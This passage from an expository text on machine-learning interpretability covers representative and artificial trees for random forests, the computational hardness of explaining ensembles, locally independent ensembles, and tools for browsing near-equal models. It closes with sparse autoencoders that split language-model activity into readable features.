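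If one tree uses features 1, 5, 6 and 8, and another uses 1, 3, 7, 8 and 9, five features appear in only one of them. With ten features in the data, the distance is 0.5. Another measure, $d_1$, compares how the trees group patients. It is the share of all pairs of patients that one tree sends to the same end point and the other tree separates. The remaining measure compares predictions $\hat{y}$ for the $n$ patients:

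$$d_2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\hat{y}_{1i} - \hat{y}_{2i}\right)^2$$

Banerjee and colleagues applied these measures to 500 trees grown from the records of 1,507 patients with kidney cancer. The trees predicted whether a surgeon would remove the whole kidney or only part of it. Each of the three measures ranked different trees first. The feature-based measure was also too coarse to identify a single best tree, since 59 trees tied for the lowest score.

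The two trees with the most representative predictions both use the size of the tumour and the patient's age, but one then uses a history of high blood pressure and the other uses an index of other illnesses. A doctor could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether high blood pressure affects the choice of operation, depending on which tree they read.

In the loan example, these measures give no basis for choosing a representative tree, because any two of the three trees are equally far apart by all of them. None of the trees contains the rule that their combined vote follows.

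Later measures try to capture more of a tree's structure. One gives a feature more weight if the tree uses it near the top. For a tree with $L$ levels of tests, the usage score of feature $v$ is

$$U(v) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\text{nodes testing } v} \frac{1}{2^{\,l-1}}$$

where $l$ is the level of the node, counted from 1 at the top. The distance between two trees is the sum of the squared differences between their usage scores. The original loan tree tests debts at the top and the other two features one level down, so its scores are 0.5 for debts and 0.25 each for missed payments and time in the job. A tree with missed payments at the top and the other two features below would be at a distance of $0.25^2 + 0.25^2 = 0.125$. By the simpler measure $d_0$ the distance would be zero, because both trees use the same three features.

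Sondag, Meinecke and colleagues (2025), in *Cluster-Based Random Forest Visualization and Interpretation*, object that this measure treats two trees as different when they contain the same rules but test the features in a different order. It also ignores thresholds, so splitting at debts of 10% of income counts the same as splitting at 40%. Sondag and colleagues instead compare each rule in one tree with the most similar rule in the other that predicts the same class. For each feature, they calculate a distance by dividing the overlap between the two rules' ranges by the longer range and subtracting the result from 1. If one rule covers ages 20 to 60 and the other ages 40 to 80, the overlap is 20 years and both ranges are 40 years long, so the distance is 0.5.

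A reader who is told that a tree is "representative" should ask in what respect, because the choice among these distances is a judgement and can change which tree the reader sees.

### Building a representative tree

An existing tree may also mislead readers, who tend to assume that the top of a tree matters most. Laabs, Kronziel and colleagues, in *Construction of Artificial Most Representative Trees by Minimizing Tree-Based Distance Measures*, warn that early splits may be uninformative, because the random choice of features can leave a node with nothing useful to split on. Kronziel, Wieder and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering-Based Artificial Tree Ensembles for Random Forest Approximation*, simulated data with 100 features, only ten of which carried any information about the outcome. Their forests considered ten random features at each node, so roughly a third of the trees had to begin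 with a meaningless split because all ten features were uninformative.

Laabs and colleagues therefore build a new tree, called an artificial representative tree, from the forest's splits. *Beyond Point Prediction* (Mairhöfer, Szymczak and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The algorithm turns each split in the forest into a tree with a single test, measures the average distance from each of these trees to all the trees in the forest, and keeps the closest. It then tries every way of adding one more split, again keeps the closest tree, and continues until another split no longer reduces the distance. Because the algorithm adds only one split at a time, it can miss a better tree that would require adding two at once.

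*Beyond Point Prediction* also tested whether such trees are more stable than ordinary ones. On almost all of 21 data sets, artificial trees grown from different parts of the data used more similar features than ordinary decision trees did. On health records from 3,683 Americans, the artificial trees used practically the same features every time. Ordinary trees of similar size predicted slightly better on some data sets and on the health records. Building the tree from a forest therefore partly solves the instability that Breiman described, usually with a small loss of accuracy. But stability doesn't show that the tree describes the forest. In this study the artificial tree replaced the forest, and the tests compared its predictions with the true outcomes.

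In *Interpreting Random Forests*, Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison that did test how well such trees describe forests. They applied 12 methods to 11 simulations and 67 real data sets, and measured separately how closely each method matched the forest's predictions and its use of features. They also counted the parts in each method's output.

The tree chosen from the forest usually best matched the forest's use of features. This was partly to be expected, because Mairhöfer and colleagues had selected it by a distance based on features. When the target was a number, its predictions often differed greatly from the forest's. In one simulation, eight of 100 features affected the outcome, through nonlinear effects and interactions. Of all the methods, the chosen tree matched the forest's use of features best and the forest's predictions worst. It typically had 671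 splits, and it used all 92 irrelevant features.

The artificial tree needed only three or four splits in the simulations with numerical targets. It generally matched the forest's predictions less well than the best methods, but it rarely included irrelevant features. Whether leaving them out is an advantage depends on what the reader wants to learn. A forest can use irrelevant features, so a tree that omits them may describe the world better but the forest less well. An auditor who suspects that a bank's forest relies on applicants' postcodes needs to see such features, while a scientist looking for the causes of a disease would prefer a tree without them.

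SLIM matched the forest's predictions most closely on 23 of the 28 real data sets with numerical targets, even though it doesn't use the forest's trees. It grows a new tree from the forest's predictions and fits a small additive model, such as a linear one, at each end point. It looked compact only because the complexity measure counted splits and left out the coefficients at the end points. Another method, GUIDE, often produced one linear model with no splits and so scored a complexity of zero. On data sets with classes, inTrees, which extracts a short list of rules from the forest, was the best match on average.

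### One tree or several

If one tree misses too much, a reader could look at a few. In the kidney cancer study, Banerjee and colleagues averaged the predictions of the 10% of trees whose predictions were most representative. This average ranked 30.4% of pairs of patients in the wrong order, compared with 34.5% for all 500 trees. On breast cancer data, the error fell less, from 30.0% to 28.8%. Fifty trees are still too many to read, but the results suggest that a forest can contain a lot of redundancy.

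The most representative trees may also resemble one another, in which case reading several of them adds little. Kronziel and colleagues therefore sorted the trees of each forest into between one and ten groups of similar trees. They chose one tree to represent each group, either an existing tree or an artificial one, and averaged the predictions of the chosen trees. For comparison, they used the most representative trees without grouping, and trees picked at random. They tested all of these approaches in two simulations and on 19 real data sets. The artificial trees took too long to build on five of the 19, so results for them cover 14.

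Sets of trees generally matched the forest's predictions better as their size increased from one tree to ten. In the simulations, artificial trees matched the forest best, particularly in small sets. On most of the real data sets, existing trees matched it better. Randomly chosen trees often did worse in small sets but came close to the carefully chosen ones in larger sets, so much of the improvement seems to come from averaging more trees, however they are chosen. Careful grouping did help artificial trees, which often matched the forest better than those Kronziel and colleagues made from random groups of its trees.

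To weigh accuracy against size, Kronziel and colleagues used a score in which lower is better:

$$n\log(\text{error}) + 4\,(\text{end points} + 1)\log n$$

Here $n$ is the number of test cases, the error is the mean squared error, and the end points are those of all trees in the set. With 1,000 test cases, an extra end point has to reduce the error by about 2.7% to improve the score. In both simulations and on most of the real data sets, the score got worse as the number of trees increased, which favours a single tree. But the 4 in the formula is a convention taken from earlier work and is not based on how much effort an end point requires of a reader.

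A set of trees also has the problem from the loan example. To predict the average of five trees, a person has to trace all five and combine the results, and no tree in the set shows how they interact. Kronziel and colleagues write that user studies are still needed to find out whether such sets help people understand a forest's predictions. Sondag and colleagues, who display a forest as groups of similar trees, ran a small study in which users thought aloud and filled in questionnaires, but this doesn't replace a scored test.

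### How hard is it for a computer?

Another approach is to study how much computation it takes to explain an ensemble exactly rather than approximately. In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) call a kind of model computationally interpretable if a computer can generate explanations of its outputs in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. The idea goes back to work by Barceló and colleagues in 2020.

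Bassan and colleagues treat an explanation as the answer to a precise question about one input, which they call an explainability query. The table applies the five queries they study to the vote of three trees and the applicant (1,1,0). For the last query, it assumes that each fact is equally likely to be yes or no, independently of the others.

| Query | Question | Answer for (1,1,0) |
|---|---|---|
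| Check sufficient reason | Do these inputs alone fix the output? | Yes for $x_1$ and $x_2$ together, no for $x_1$ alone |
| Minimum sufficient reason | What is the smallest set of inputs that fixes the output? | $x_1$ and $x_2$ |
| Minimum change required | How few inputs have to change to alter the output? | One, either $x_1$ or $x_2$ |
| Count completions | With some inputs fixed, how often does the output stay the same when the rest vary? | With $x_1$ fixed, in 3 of 4 cases |
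| Shapley value | How much does each input add to the output, averaged over all orders of revealing the inputs? | $+\tfrac{1}{3}$, $+\tfrac{1}{3}$ and $-\tfrac{1}{6}$ |

The Shapley values add up to $\tfrac{1}{2}$, which is the difference between the output, 1, and its average over all eight applicants, $\tfrac{1}{2}$.

With three inputs, anyone can work these out by hand, but it gets harder as models grow. To check whether some inputs fix the output of a single tree, a computer follows every branch compatible with those inputs and checks whether all the end points it reaches give the same prediction. This takes only one pass through the tree. In a forest, the end point reached in one tree can limit which end points are reachable in another, so the computer has to find out whether any possible combination would change the vote.

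The next table summarises the results of Bassan and colleagues and of earlier work they build on. "Fast" means polynomial time. "Hard" means no polynomial-time method exists if P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe. "Harder" means the problem is in a class they believe is more difficult still, because even checking a proposed answer can be hard.

| Query | One tree | Many trees | One linear model | Many linear models |
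|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check sufficient reason | Fast | Hard | Fast | Hard |
| Minimum change required | Fast | Hard | Fast | Hard |
| Minimum sufficient reason | Hard | Harder | Fast | Harder |
| Count completions | Fast | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| Shapley value | Fast | Hard | Hard | Hard |

Every query is harder to answer for an ensemble of trees than for a single tree, which gives Breiman's two grades a mathematical counterpart. For linear models, the gap is clear for three of the five queries. The other two are hard even for a single linear model. If the weights are small whole numbers, these two become manageable for a single model but stay hard for an ensemble. Neural networks show no such gap, because a computer can quickly merge several networks into one larger network that gives the same outputs.

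Bassan and colleagues prove that the queries remain hard even when every member is below some small fixed size. Using simpler members therefore doesn't generally remove the difficulty, which comes from combining them.

Using fewer members makes queries easier for ensembles of trees but not of linear models, where two can be enough to make a query hard. Suppose each yes/no input decides whether one number from a list is added to a sum. One linear model outputs 1 if the sum is at least 16, another outputs 1 if it is at most 16, and the ensemble outputs 1 only when both do, which requires a sum of exactly 16. Finding out whether any change to an input with output 0 could produce a 1 then means finding out whether some of the numbers add up to 16. This is the subset-sum problem, which is easy for a short list such as 3, 5, 8 and 13 (3 + 13 = 16) but NP-complete in general. Bassan and colleagues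 use it to show that two linear models are enough to make checking a sufficient reason and finding the minimum change hard. The proof that finding a minimum sufficient reason reaches the "harder" class uses five.

A few trees remain manageable because a computer can go through all combinations of their end points. With $k$ trees of at most $m$ end points each, there are at most

$$m^k$$

combinations. Three trees with ten end points each have 1,000. A forest of 500 such trees has $10^{500}$, far too many to go through. For any fixed number of trees, four of the five queries therefore take polynomial time. The exception is the minimum sufficient reason, which is hard even for one tree. A slightly weaker version is manageable, in which the computer finds a set from which no input can be removed, though a smaller set may exist elsewhere.

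Bassan and colleagues conclude from this that a few deep trees are better than many shallow ones. Three trees with 1,000 end points each have a billion combinations, few enough for a computer to work through. But a person reading the trees would face 3,000 end points, and a researcher who measured interpretability by size would rate them as very poor.

These worst-case results show that no method can be fast for every ensemble, but they don't establish how long a particular forest will take. Researchers have had some success with programs that translate a forest into a logical formula and search it. A bank that needs an exact explanation for one refusal may well get it, but can't be sure of that in advance.

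### What the computer's effort leaves out

Bassan and colleagues distinguish their approach from research on human understanding, and their measure can differ from how well people understand a model. It classifies kinds of model, so it rates the seven-node loan tree and a tree with 10,000 nodes the same. Like the structural definition from physics, it also ignores what the features mean. Lipton's conclusion that no family of models is interpretable by nature is hard to reconcile with any measure of this type, unless "interpretable" means something different in each case.

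The rankings can also be the reverse of what people find easy. A single linear model is more interpretable than a single tree when measured by the minimum sufficient reason query, but people in Friedler and colleagues' experiment did better with trees than with logistic regressions. The tasks were different, but nobody has shown that the time a computer needs to answer any of the five queries predicts how well people do on any task.

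An explanation can also be quick to compute without being useful. Suppose 401 one-question trees vote, each with its own yes/no input, and all 401 answers are yes. Finding a minimum sufficient reason is easy despite the number of trees, because the computer only has to count, and any 201 of the inputs will do. That explanation is exact and as short as possible, but few people would read all 201 items. The rule "at least 201 of 401" would tell them everything, yet none of the five queries returns it.

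## Ensembles trained to find different rules

The trees in a random forest differ by chance, and no tree has to make sense on its own. An ensemble can also be trained so that each member follows one possible rule, and a person reads the members one at a time to decide which to believe. Ross, Pan and Doshi-Velez (2018) proposed local independence training for this purpose in *Learning Qualitatively Diverse and Interpretable Rules for Classification*. When several different rules fit the data equally well, ordinary training tends to return a mixture of them, which they argue is likely to be harder to understand than any one rule alone.

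### Two rules for the same loans

Suppose the bank describes each past applicant by two numbers, $x_1$ for how light the debts are and $x_2$ for how long the applicant has held the current job, with zero as the midpoint of each. In its records the two numbers always have the same sign. Applicants with two positive numbers repaid, and applicants with two negative numbers defaulted. The bank could predict repayment whenever $x_1 > 0$, whenever $x_2 > 0$, or whenever $x_1 + x_2 > 0$, and each rule would be right about every past loan. For an applicant with heavy debts and a long-held job, with $x_1 = -2$ and $x_2 = 1$, only the rule $x_2 > 0$ predicts repayment. The bank can't use held-out accuracy to check that prediction, because no past applicant had numbers with opposite signs.

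Ross and colleagues train all the members at once and minimise

$$\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathcal{L}(\theta_m) + \lambda \sum_{a<b} \mathbb{E}_x\left[\cos^2\left(\nabla f_a(x), \nabla f_b(x)\right)\right]$$

Here $M$ is the number of members, $\theta_m$ are the parameters of member $m$, and $\mathcal{L}(\theta_m)$ is its error on the training data. The first sum trains every member to be accurate by itself, whereas in a forest only the vote has to be accurate. The second sum adds a penalty for each pair of members that respond to the features in similar ways. The gradient $\nabla f_a(x)$ lists how fast the output of member $a$ changes as each feature increases slightly from its value in $x$. The cosine of the angle between two gradients is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Squaring the cosine penalizes 1 and −1 equally. $\mathbb{E}_x$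 is the average over the training cases, and $\lambda$, which was 0.1 in all the 2018 experiments, sets the strength of the penalty.

The table applies this to pairs of rules for the loans.

| Members | Gradients | Squared cosine | Errors on past loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 + x_2$ twice | (1, 1) and (1, 1) | 1 | None |
| $x_1$ and $x_1 + x_2$ | (1, 0) and (1, 1) | 0.5 | None |
| $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$ | (1, 1) and (1, −1) | 0 | Many by the second member |
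| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0 | None |

Only the last pair makes no errors and incurs no penalty. No other pair of linear rules can do this if the records cover every combination of two positive or two negative numbers. A linear rule must have no negative weights to classify all those loans correctly, and two gradients with no negative entries are at right angles only if the rules use no feature in common.

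If an applicant's features change by small random amounts $\delta$, the outputs of the two members change by about $\delta \cdot \nabla f_a(x)$ and $\delta \cdot \nabla f_b(x)$. The correlation between these changes equals the cosine of the angle between the gradients. When the gradients are at right angles, the changes are statistically independent, which is the "local independence" in the method's name.

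The researcher has to choose $M$ in advance. An ensemble can have no more fully independent members than there are features. With two features, for example, at most two gradients can be at right angles to each other. When Ross and colleagues set $M$ too high, some members became inaccurate, so a loss of accuracy can indicate when to stop increasing $M$.

### Three experiments with known rules

Ross and colleagues tested the method on data for which they knew the valid rules. The first experiment used points in a plane and three pairs of rules. The first pair was the one from the loan example, the second was that pair rotated by 60 degrees, and the third used the signs of $2xy$ and $x^2 - y^2$. Each rule in the last two pairs depends on both features, so a method that searches for rules by leaving features out could not find them. Two neural networks trained together recovered each pair fairly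 well, while a network trained in the usual way learned a mixture of the two rules.

The second experiment had eight features and four rules, each based on its own two features. Ross and colleagues trained only on cases where all four rules gave the same answer. They then tested each model four times, each time treating a different rule as correct. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four standard kinds of model.

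| Model | Training data | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 | Rule 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 99 | 70 | 75 | 61 | 49 |
| Decision tree | 100 | 57 | 77 | 54 | 57 |
| Random forest | 100 | 67 | 72 | 56 | 50 |
| Support vector machine | 100 | 47 | 55 | 59 | 65 |

A model that had learned one of the rules would score close to 100 in that rule's column, but none scored above 77. Following every branch of the tree would not have revealed any of the four rules intact, even though many researchers call decision trees and logistic regression interpretable. The forest did no better at separating the rules, although its trees differed from one another. But in an ensemble of neural networks trained with the penalty, each member matched one of the four rules very closely.

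The third experiment used images, where the penalty can fail. In photographs of handwritten digits, some pixels near the edge are always black. Suppose two members both base their prediction on the same feature $x_1$, and each also gives a weight of 10 to a different pixel that never changes. Their gradients are (1, 10, 0) and (1, 0, 10), so the squared cosine is

$$\left(\frac{1}{101}\right)^2 \approx 0.0001$$

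The penalty is almost zero, yet the two members give the same answer for every real image. Ross and colleagues observed this in networks trained on raw images of digits. They also warn that members could divide the pixels between them, each using every second one. Their gradients would then be at right angles even though both members respond to the same shapes.

They therefore first trained another network, an autoencoder, to compress each image into a short list of numbers, and applied the penalty to those numbers. The images showed simple shapes that varied in size, horizontal position and vertical position, among other things. In each training image, these three were either all above their medians or all below, so any one of them was enough to predict the label. Two of the three members learned the horizontal and vertical positions almost perfectly. The third learned size less well, because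 the compressed numbers mixed size with position. It also misclassified some training images, giving up some accuracy to stay independent of the other two.

In all three experiments, Ross and colleagues could score the members against the correct rules. These scores are objective, but they measure whether a member learned a rule, and nobody tested whether people could understand it. For the image classifiers, they also generated pictures of what each member responds to most strongly, and judged from them that each member seemed to depend mostly on one property. They left the question of whether the members are more interpretable than the mixtures to future user studies.

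The tests were also easier than real use. Ross and colleagues knew how many rules there were, and that each rule could classify the training data perfectly. They say the method worked fairly well with noise in separate experiments, but still needed testing on rules that only partly predict the label.

### Two clinicians and a puzzling sign

The follow-up, *Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models* (Ross, Pan and colleagues, 2019), used real data, including more than a million intensive care records, from which the networks predicted whether a patient would die in hospital. For each network in the ensemble, the team plotted each feature's gradients across patients, which show whether a higher value tends to raise or lower the predicted risk.

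High levels of urea nitrogen and creatinine in the blood are both signs of kidney failure. Networks trained in the usual way predicted a higher risk for patients with more urea nitrogen but a somewhat lower risk for patients with more creatinine, which confused the two intensive care clinicians who discussed the plots with the team. With local independence training, one of the ensemble's two members linked high creatinine to a higher risk, as the clinicians expected. The team concluded that the two blood tests largely carry the same information.

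That can reverse the sign of a coefficient. For example, if urea nitrogen $u$ and creatinine $c$ were always equal after scaling, a model that computes $u + c$ and one that computes $3u - c$ would give every patient the same risk. A reader could learn nothing about kidneys from the minus sign in the second model. Lipton describes a similar problem in an example about flu vaccination, where a coefficient changes sign depending on the other features.

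Reading the members was useful here because it suggested a fact that anyone can check by computing the correlation between the two tests. It is weaker evidence that the new member's rule is a better way to assess patients. The penalty encourages members to divide related features between them, so a member that makes little use of urea nitrogen has to get information about the kidneys from other features. The clinicians also recognised the result as sensible because it matched what they already knew, much as the Colorado judge in Breiman's story recognised District N.

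The follow-up offers better evidence about prediction. The team measured predictive accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above one who survived. With only 1,000 training records, ensembles trained with the penalty scored 0.711, compared with 0.684 for networks that differed only in their random starting points. With all the records, both scored 0.750. On the small data set, two strongly independent members improved prediction about as much as thirteen weakly independent ones, which leaves fewer models for a person to read. But each member predicted less well on its own as the penalty grew.

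The units of the features can also change which members the method counts as different. Gradients of (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, so their squared cosine is 0. Recording the second feature in units that make its values ten times larger changes the same two models' gradients to (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), and raises the squared cosine to 0.96. Ross and colleagues recommend putting all features on a common scale first. This removes the dependence on the original units, but the choice of scale still affects which rules a reader sees.

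### What a reader can and cannot learn from a member

A bank that reads the two loan rules learns that it cannot tell from its records whether debts or time in the job matters. It also learns that applicants with one positive and one negative number could settle the question. If it approves some of these loans and waits, the outcomes will favour one rule or the other. Reading an ensemble's members is a good way to find candidate rules and see where they disagree, before using other evidence to choose between them.

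People can also spot defects in a classifier. Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025) worked with image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with stored examples called prototypes, in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*. They added a coloured square to the training photographs of 100 out of 200 bird species, with a different colour for each species, and the classifier learned to rely on the squares. They then asked 31 people recruited online to remove every prototype that focused entirely on a square. Whenever someone removed one, the program switched to a version of the classifier that did not use it and was almost as accurate. People removed 80.8 prototypes on average, in about 34 minutes, and accuracy fell by only half a percentage point.

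This is good evidence that people without training can find a defect when someone has told them what it looks like, but weaker evidence that they can find defects nobody expects. The number of prototypes removed had a standard deviation of 44.6, so people given the same classifier and instructions disagreed widely about how much was wrong with it.

A part of a model that looks useless may still contribute to its accuracy. Donnelly and colleagues also examined a skin cancer classifier with 21 prototypes, and judged that ten of them either duplicated another or did not focus on the relevant patch of skin. Removing nine of the ten raised accuracy slightly, from 70.4% to 71.0%. The program warned that it could not remove the tenth without a substantial loss of accuracy. When the researchers removed it as a test, accuracy fell to 57.9%. The picture and the drop in accuracy don't show whether the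 prototype captured something medically relevant that the researchers did not recognise, or an accident of how the photographs were taken, which would help only on test images from the same collection.

The same gap exists for the loans. Both rules fit every record, but perhaps neither light debts nor a long-held job causes people to repay. Both might result from living in a region with a strong economy, and then these rules could fail when the bank opens branches elsewhere. A reader who finds one rule more sensible is drawing on outside knowledge, which may be correct, but the ensemble provides no evidence for it.

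One person's reading of the ensemble cannot show that it is more interpretable than an ordinary one, because that comparison requires someone to read both kinds without knowing which is which. A member may also seem to "make sense" because it is plausible, and in earlier experiments plausibility was a poor guide to what people could do with a model.

### An inspection that would carry more weight

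Suppose a hospital wants to know whether local independence training produces mortality models that doctors find easier to understand. It could train twenty ensembles with the penalty and twenty without it as a control, using the same data and number of members, and keep only members above some minimum accuracy. If doctors describe a clear rule for 70% of the members trained with the penalty, compared with 30% of the control members, the penalty appears to help a lot. If the control figure is 68%, it appears to make little difference.

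The hospital should then draw perhaps thirty members at random from each group, so that nobody can pick the ones that look best. The doctors should see the plots one at a time, in mixed order and without labels. Showing an ensemble's members side by side would reveal whether it was trained with the penalty, because the penalty makes members visibly different from one another.

Each doctor would work alone, write down the rule that the member seems to follow, and mark any association that looks medically wrong. The hospital should decide beforehand what counts as a clear rule or a defect. It should also report how far the doctors agreed beyond what chance would produce. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, is

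$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of members on which two doctors agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Suppose two doctors each call 80% of the members sensible and agree on 74% of them. That sounds high, but two people who handed out the same number of approvals at random would agree on $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$. Kappa is therefore only 0.19, and the hospital could not treat "sensible" as a property of the models.

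Some of the plots should come from models with a known rule or a planted defect, as in the experiments with eight features and with coloured squares. The hospital could then count how many defects the doctors found and how often they reported one that was not there. It could also ask a second group of doctors to predict each member's output for new patients using only the first group's descriptions. A description that sounds convincing but doesn't help anyone predict the model would fail this test. Sixty plots at three minutes each would take a doctor three hours, which would cost little compared with training and deploying a hospital model.

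Researchers can also use a timed task to choose among accurate models. Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, trained 500 decision trees for each data set and kept those above a minimum accuracy. Machine learning researchers then predicted the outputs of one tree at a time. After each round, an algorithm used their response times to choose a tree that people would probably work through faster. Response times fell over ten rounds. The final tree for mushroom data had few nodes and short paths, while the one for census data used few features, so no single measure of size would have found both.

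Only nine people took part in the test on mushroom data and seven in the test on census data, and the differences were not statistically significant. In an earlier attempt with online workers, two trees with quite different path lengths had mean times of 31.6 and 30.9 seconds. These times were too close to guide a search. The same paper used local independence training to build a pool of neural networks, but people never saw those networks, so the experiment does not fill the gap that Ross and colleagues left.

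### Browsing hundreds of near-equal models

Local independence training gives a reader a handful of members, while other tools let people search a whole Rashomon set, or a large part of one. One reason to do this is that accuracy often can't identify a best model. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) examined 50 medical models with similar scores and found that those that did well on one held-out set often did worse on another. Formal tests revealed two inferior models that would probably have gone unnoticed otherwise. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) presents the choice as an opportunity, because users can look for a model that fits their knowledge of the subject without writing that knowledge down in advance.

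*TimberTrek* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) is a tool of this kind for small decision trees. Its main example is a set of 1,365 trees that predict whether a defendant will reoffend, all with a training loss at most 5% above that of the best tree. The tool arranges the trees in rings. The innermost ring shows the first test in each tree, with wider segments for tests that more trees use, and each further ring shows the next test. Users can click on a segment to see only the trees it represents, filter trees by the features they use, and open several trees side by side.

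More than half of the trees begin with the number of past offences, and all of them use it. Only 33 trees use neither age nor sex. Two users who apply the same filter will get the same counts, which is an advantage over looking at a few printed trees. Users still have to interpret the counts, because a tree that doesn't use age can treat young and old defendants differently if the two groups tend to have different numbers of past offences.

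Wang and colleagues did not run a user study of TimberTrek, though people sometimes mention it as a tool that helps experts choose better models. They describe two imaginary users, a data scientist who wants a fair model for bail decisions and a developer who wants a simple one for insurance quotes. They suggest that future researchers use the tool to study how people choose models.

Evaluations of similar tools have relied mainly on users' opinions. *VAR* (Jin, 2025) presents a tool that displays near-equal trees as coloured dots on a chart. Five experts selected models first by their usual numerical methods and then with the tool. They praised its speed and flexibility but complained that dots overlapped. Nobody measured whether they chose better models with it, and they all used it second, when they already knew the task. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes GAM Changer, which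 doctors have used to correct individual models by hand. Seven data scientists found it easy to understand and enjoyable to use. Their response is a reason to develop the tool further, but it doesn't show that their corrections improved anything.

Sets of near-equal models that people could browse are becoming easier to produce. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that recovers almost all of the near-optimal trees for a data set with far less time and memory than before. *Equally Good, Yet Different* (2026) adds a dashboard for models from programs that automatically train many candidates. One of its displays compares the three most important features of the reference model with the features that rank highest in most of the near-equal models. *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (2023) had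 left open the question of how people can take in so many alternatives.

The best test of whether choice helps is a controlled experiment by Rosenberger, Schröppel and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Rashomon Effect*. They trained 92 models of demand for rental bikes, all with similar accuracy. Each was an additive model, which adds up the separate effects of features, such as temperature and time of day, and of a few pairs of features. Each effect is shown as a graph. The models differed in how many features they used and how detailed the curves were. The 108 participants, all with management experience, looked at several models and rated how helpful each one was. Then 53 of them received a model that an algorithm chose to suit their ratings, and the other 55 received one at random. Everyone used their model to write five insights for a bike rental company.

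The 53 people ended up with 44 different models, which Rosenberger and colleagues take as evidence that people need different things from a model. But if each person had picked one of the 92 models at random, they would be expected to end up with about 40 different ones, so the number alone is not good evidence of different needs. The ratings are better evidence, because individuals often consistently liked or disliked a particular setting, such as one that forces a curve to go in only one direction.

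Giving people a model that matched their ratings did not measurably help them. Their insights scored 1.82 out of 6 on average, compared with 1.88 for people given a random model, and the two groups rated the usefulness of their models at 5.98 and 5.97 respectively. Rosenberger and colleagues suggest that the models may have been too similar for the choice to matter, or the task too simple. Most of the insights only described the graphs, for example by noting that rentals rose towards the evening, and almost any of the 92 models would have been good enough for that.

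## Features inside language models: human ratings and automatic scores

The two loan rules were readable because each was short and used named quantities. A large language model has no parts like that. It is a neural network that takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Each layer of the network turns one long list of numbers into another. A neuron, which produces one number in such a list, is the obvious part to inspect. A researcher can collect the texts on which a neuron is most active and look for what they have in common.

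The inputs that activate a single neuron often seem to have nothing in common. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A well-known neuron in an image classifier responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

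The usual explanation is superposition. On this hypothesis, a network represents more patterns than it has neurons by using a combination of neurons for each pattern. The combinations rarely interfere, because most patterns are absent from any given text. Suppose two neurons represent three kinds of text. Contracts produce the activity (1, 0), recipes produce (0, 1) and poems produce (0.6, 0.8). The first neuron responds to both contracts and poems, so someone who looks only at that neuron can't make sense of it. Activity along the direction (0.6, 0.8), which combines both neurons, is strongest for poems.

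Neurons can also have several meanings without superposition. Imagine a network with a single on/off neuron and four equally common kinds of text, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron responds to one kind, the network predicts that kind perfectly and has to guess among three tokens for the others, so its average error is

$$\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$$

If the neuron responds to two kinds, the network always guesses between two tokens, and its average error is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training that minimises this error therefore favours the neuron with two meanings. Bricken and colleagues use this example to explain why the networks they trained to avoid superposition still had neurons that were hard to interpret.

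### Splitting activity into features

They turned instead to a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the first network's activity as a sum of features. A feature here is a pattern that a direction in the network's activity responds to. If $\mathbf{x}$ is the list of neuron activities for one token, the autoencoder approximates it as

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

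where $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is how active the feature is (never below zero), and $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant. Training minimises

$$\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})$$

The first term penalises inaccurate copies, and the second penalises activity, so that only a few features are active at once. In the example with two neurons, the autoencoder could exactly reproduce (0.6, 0.8) with one unit of the poem feature, or with 0.6 of the contract feature plus 0.8 of the recipe feature. The activity adds up to 1 in the first case and 1.4 in the second, so the penalty favours the poem feature.

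Bricken and colleagues applied this to a language model with one layer and 512 neurons. They trained autoencoders of several sizes on eight billion records of the neurons' activity, and studied one with 4,096 features most closely. The formula doesn't refer to meaning, so someone still had to read the texts that activate each feature and label it. The team had looked for a number, like test error, that they could use to judge whether the autoencoder was working, but found none that satisfied them. One candidate from information theory did not generally match how interpretable the features seemed.

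For a few features, the label can be checked against a simple computer test. One feature responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share rises from 25% when the feature is barely active to 98% when its activity is above 5, so someone who saw only the strongest examples would mistake it for an almost perfect detector of Arabic script.

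Bricken and colleagues warn that many polysemantic neurons appear to have one meaning in the texts that activate them most, and that their other meanings appear only at lower levels of activation. In defence of labels based on the strongest examples, they point out that strong activation affects the model's output more, so it is the most important part to get right.

### One rater and 412 intervals

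The researchers picked the features with simple tests because those features were easy to analyse. To find out how interpretable a typical feature was, they relied on a human rater, writing that they had no metric they trusted more. Of the 4,096 features, they first set aside 460 that were never or almost never active. For each feature or neuron in the sample, they divided the range from zero to its maximum activity into 11 equal intervals and drew texts from across the intervals, so that the strongest examples would not dominate.

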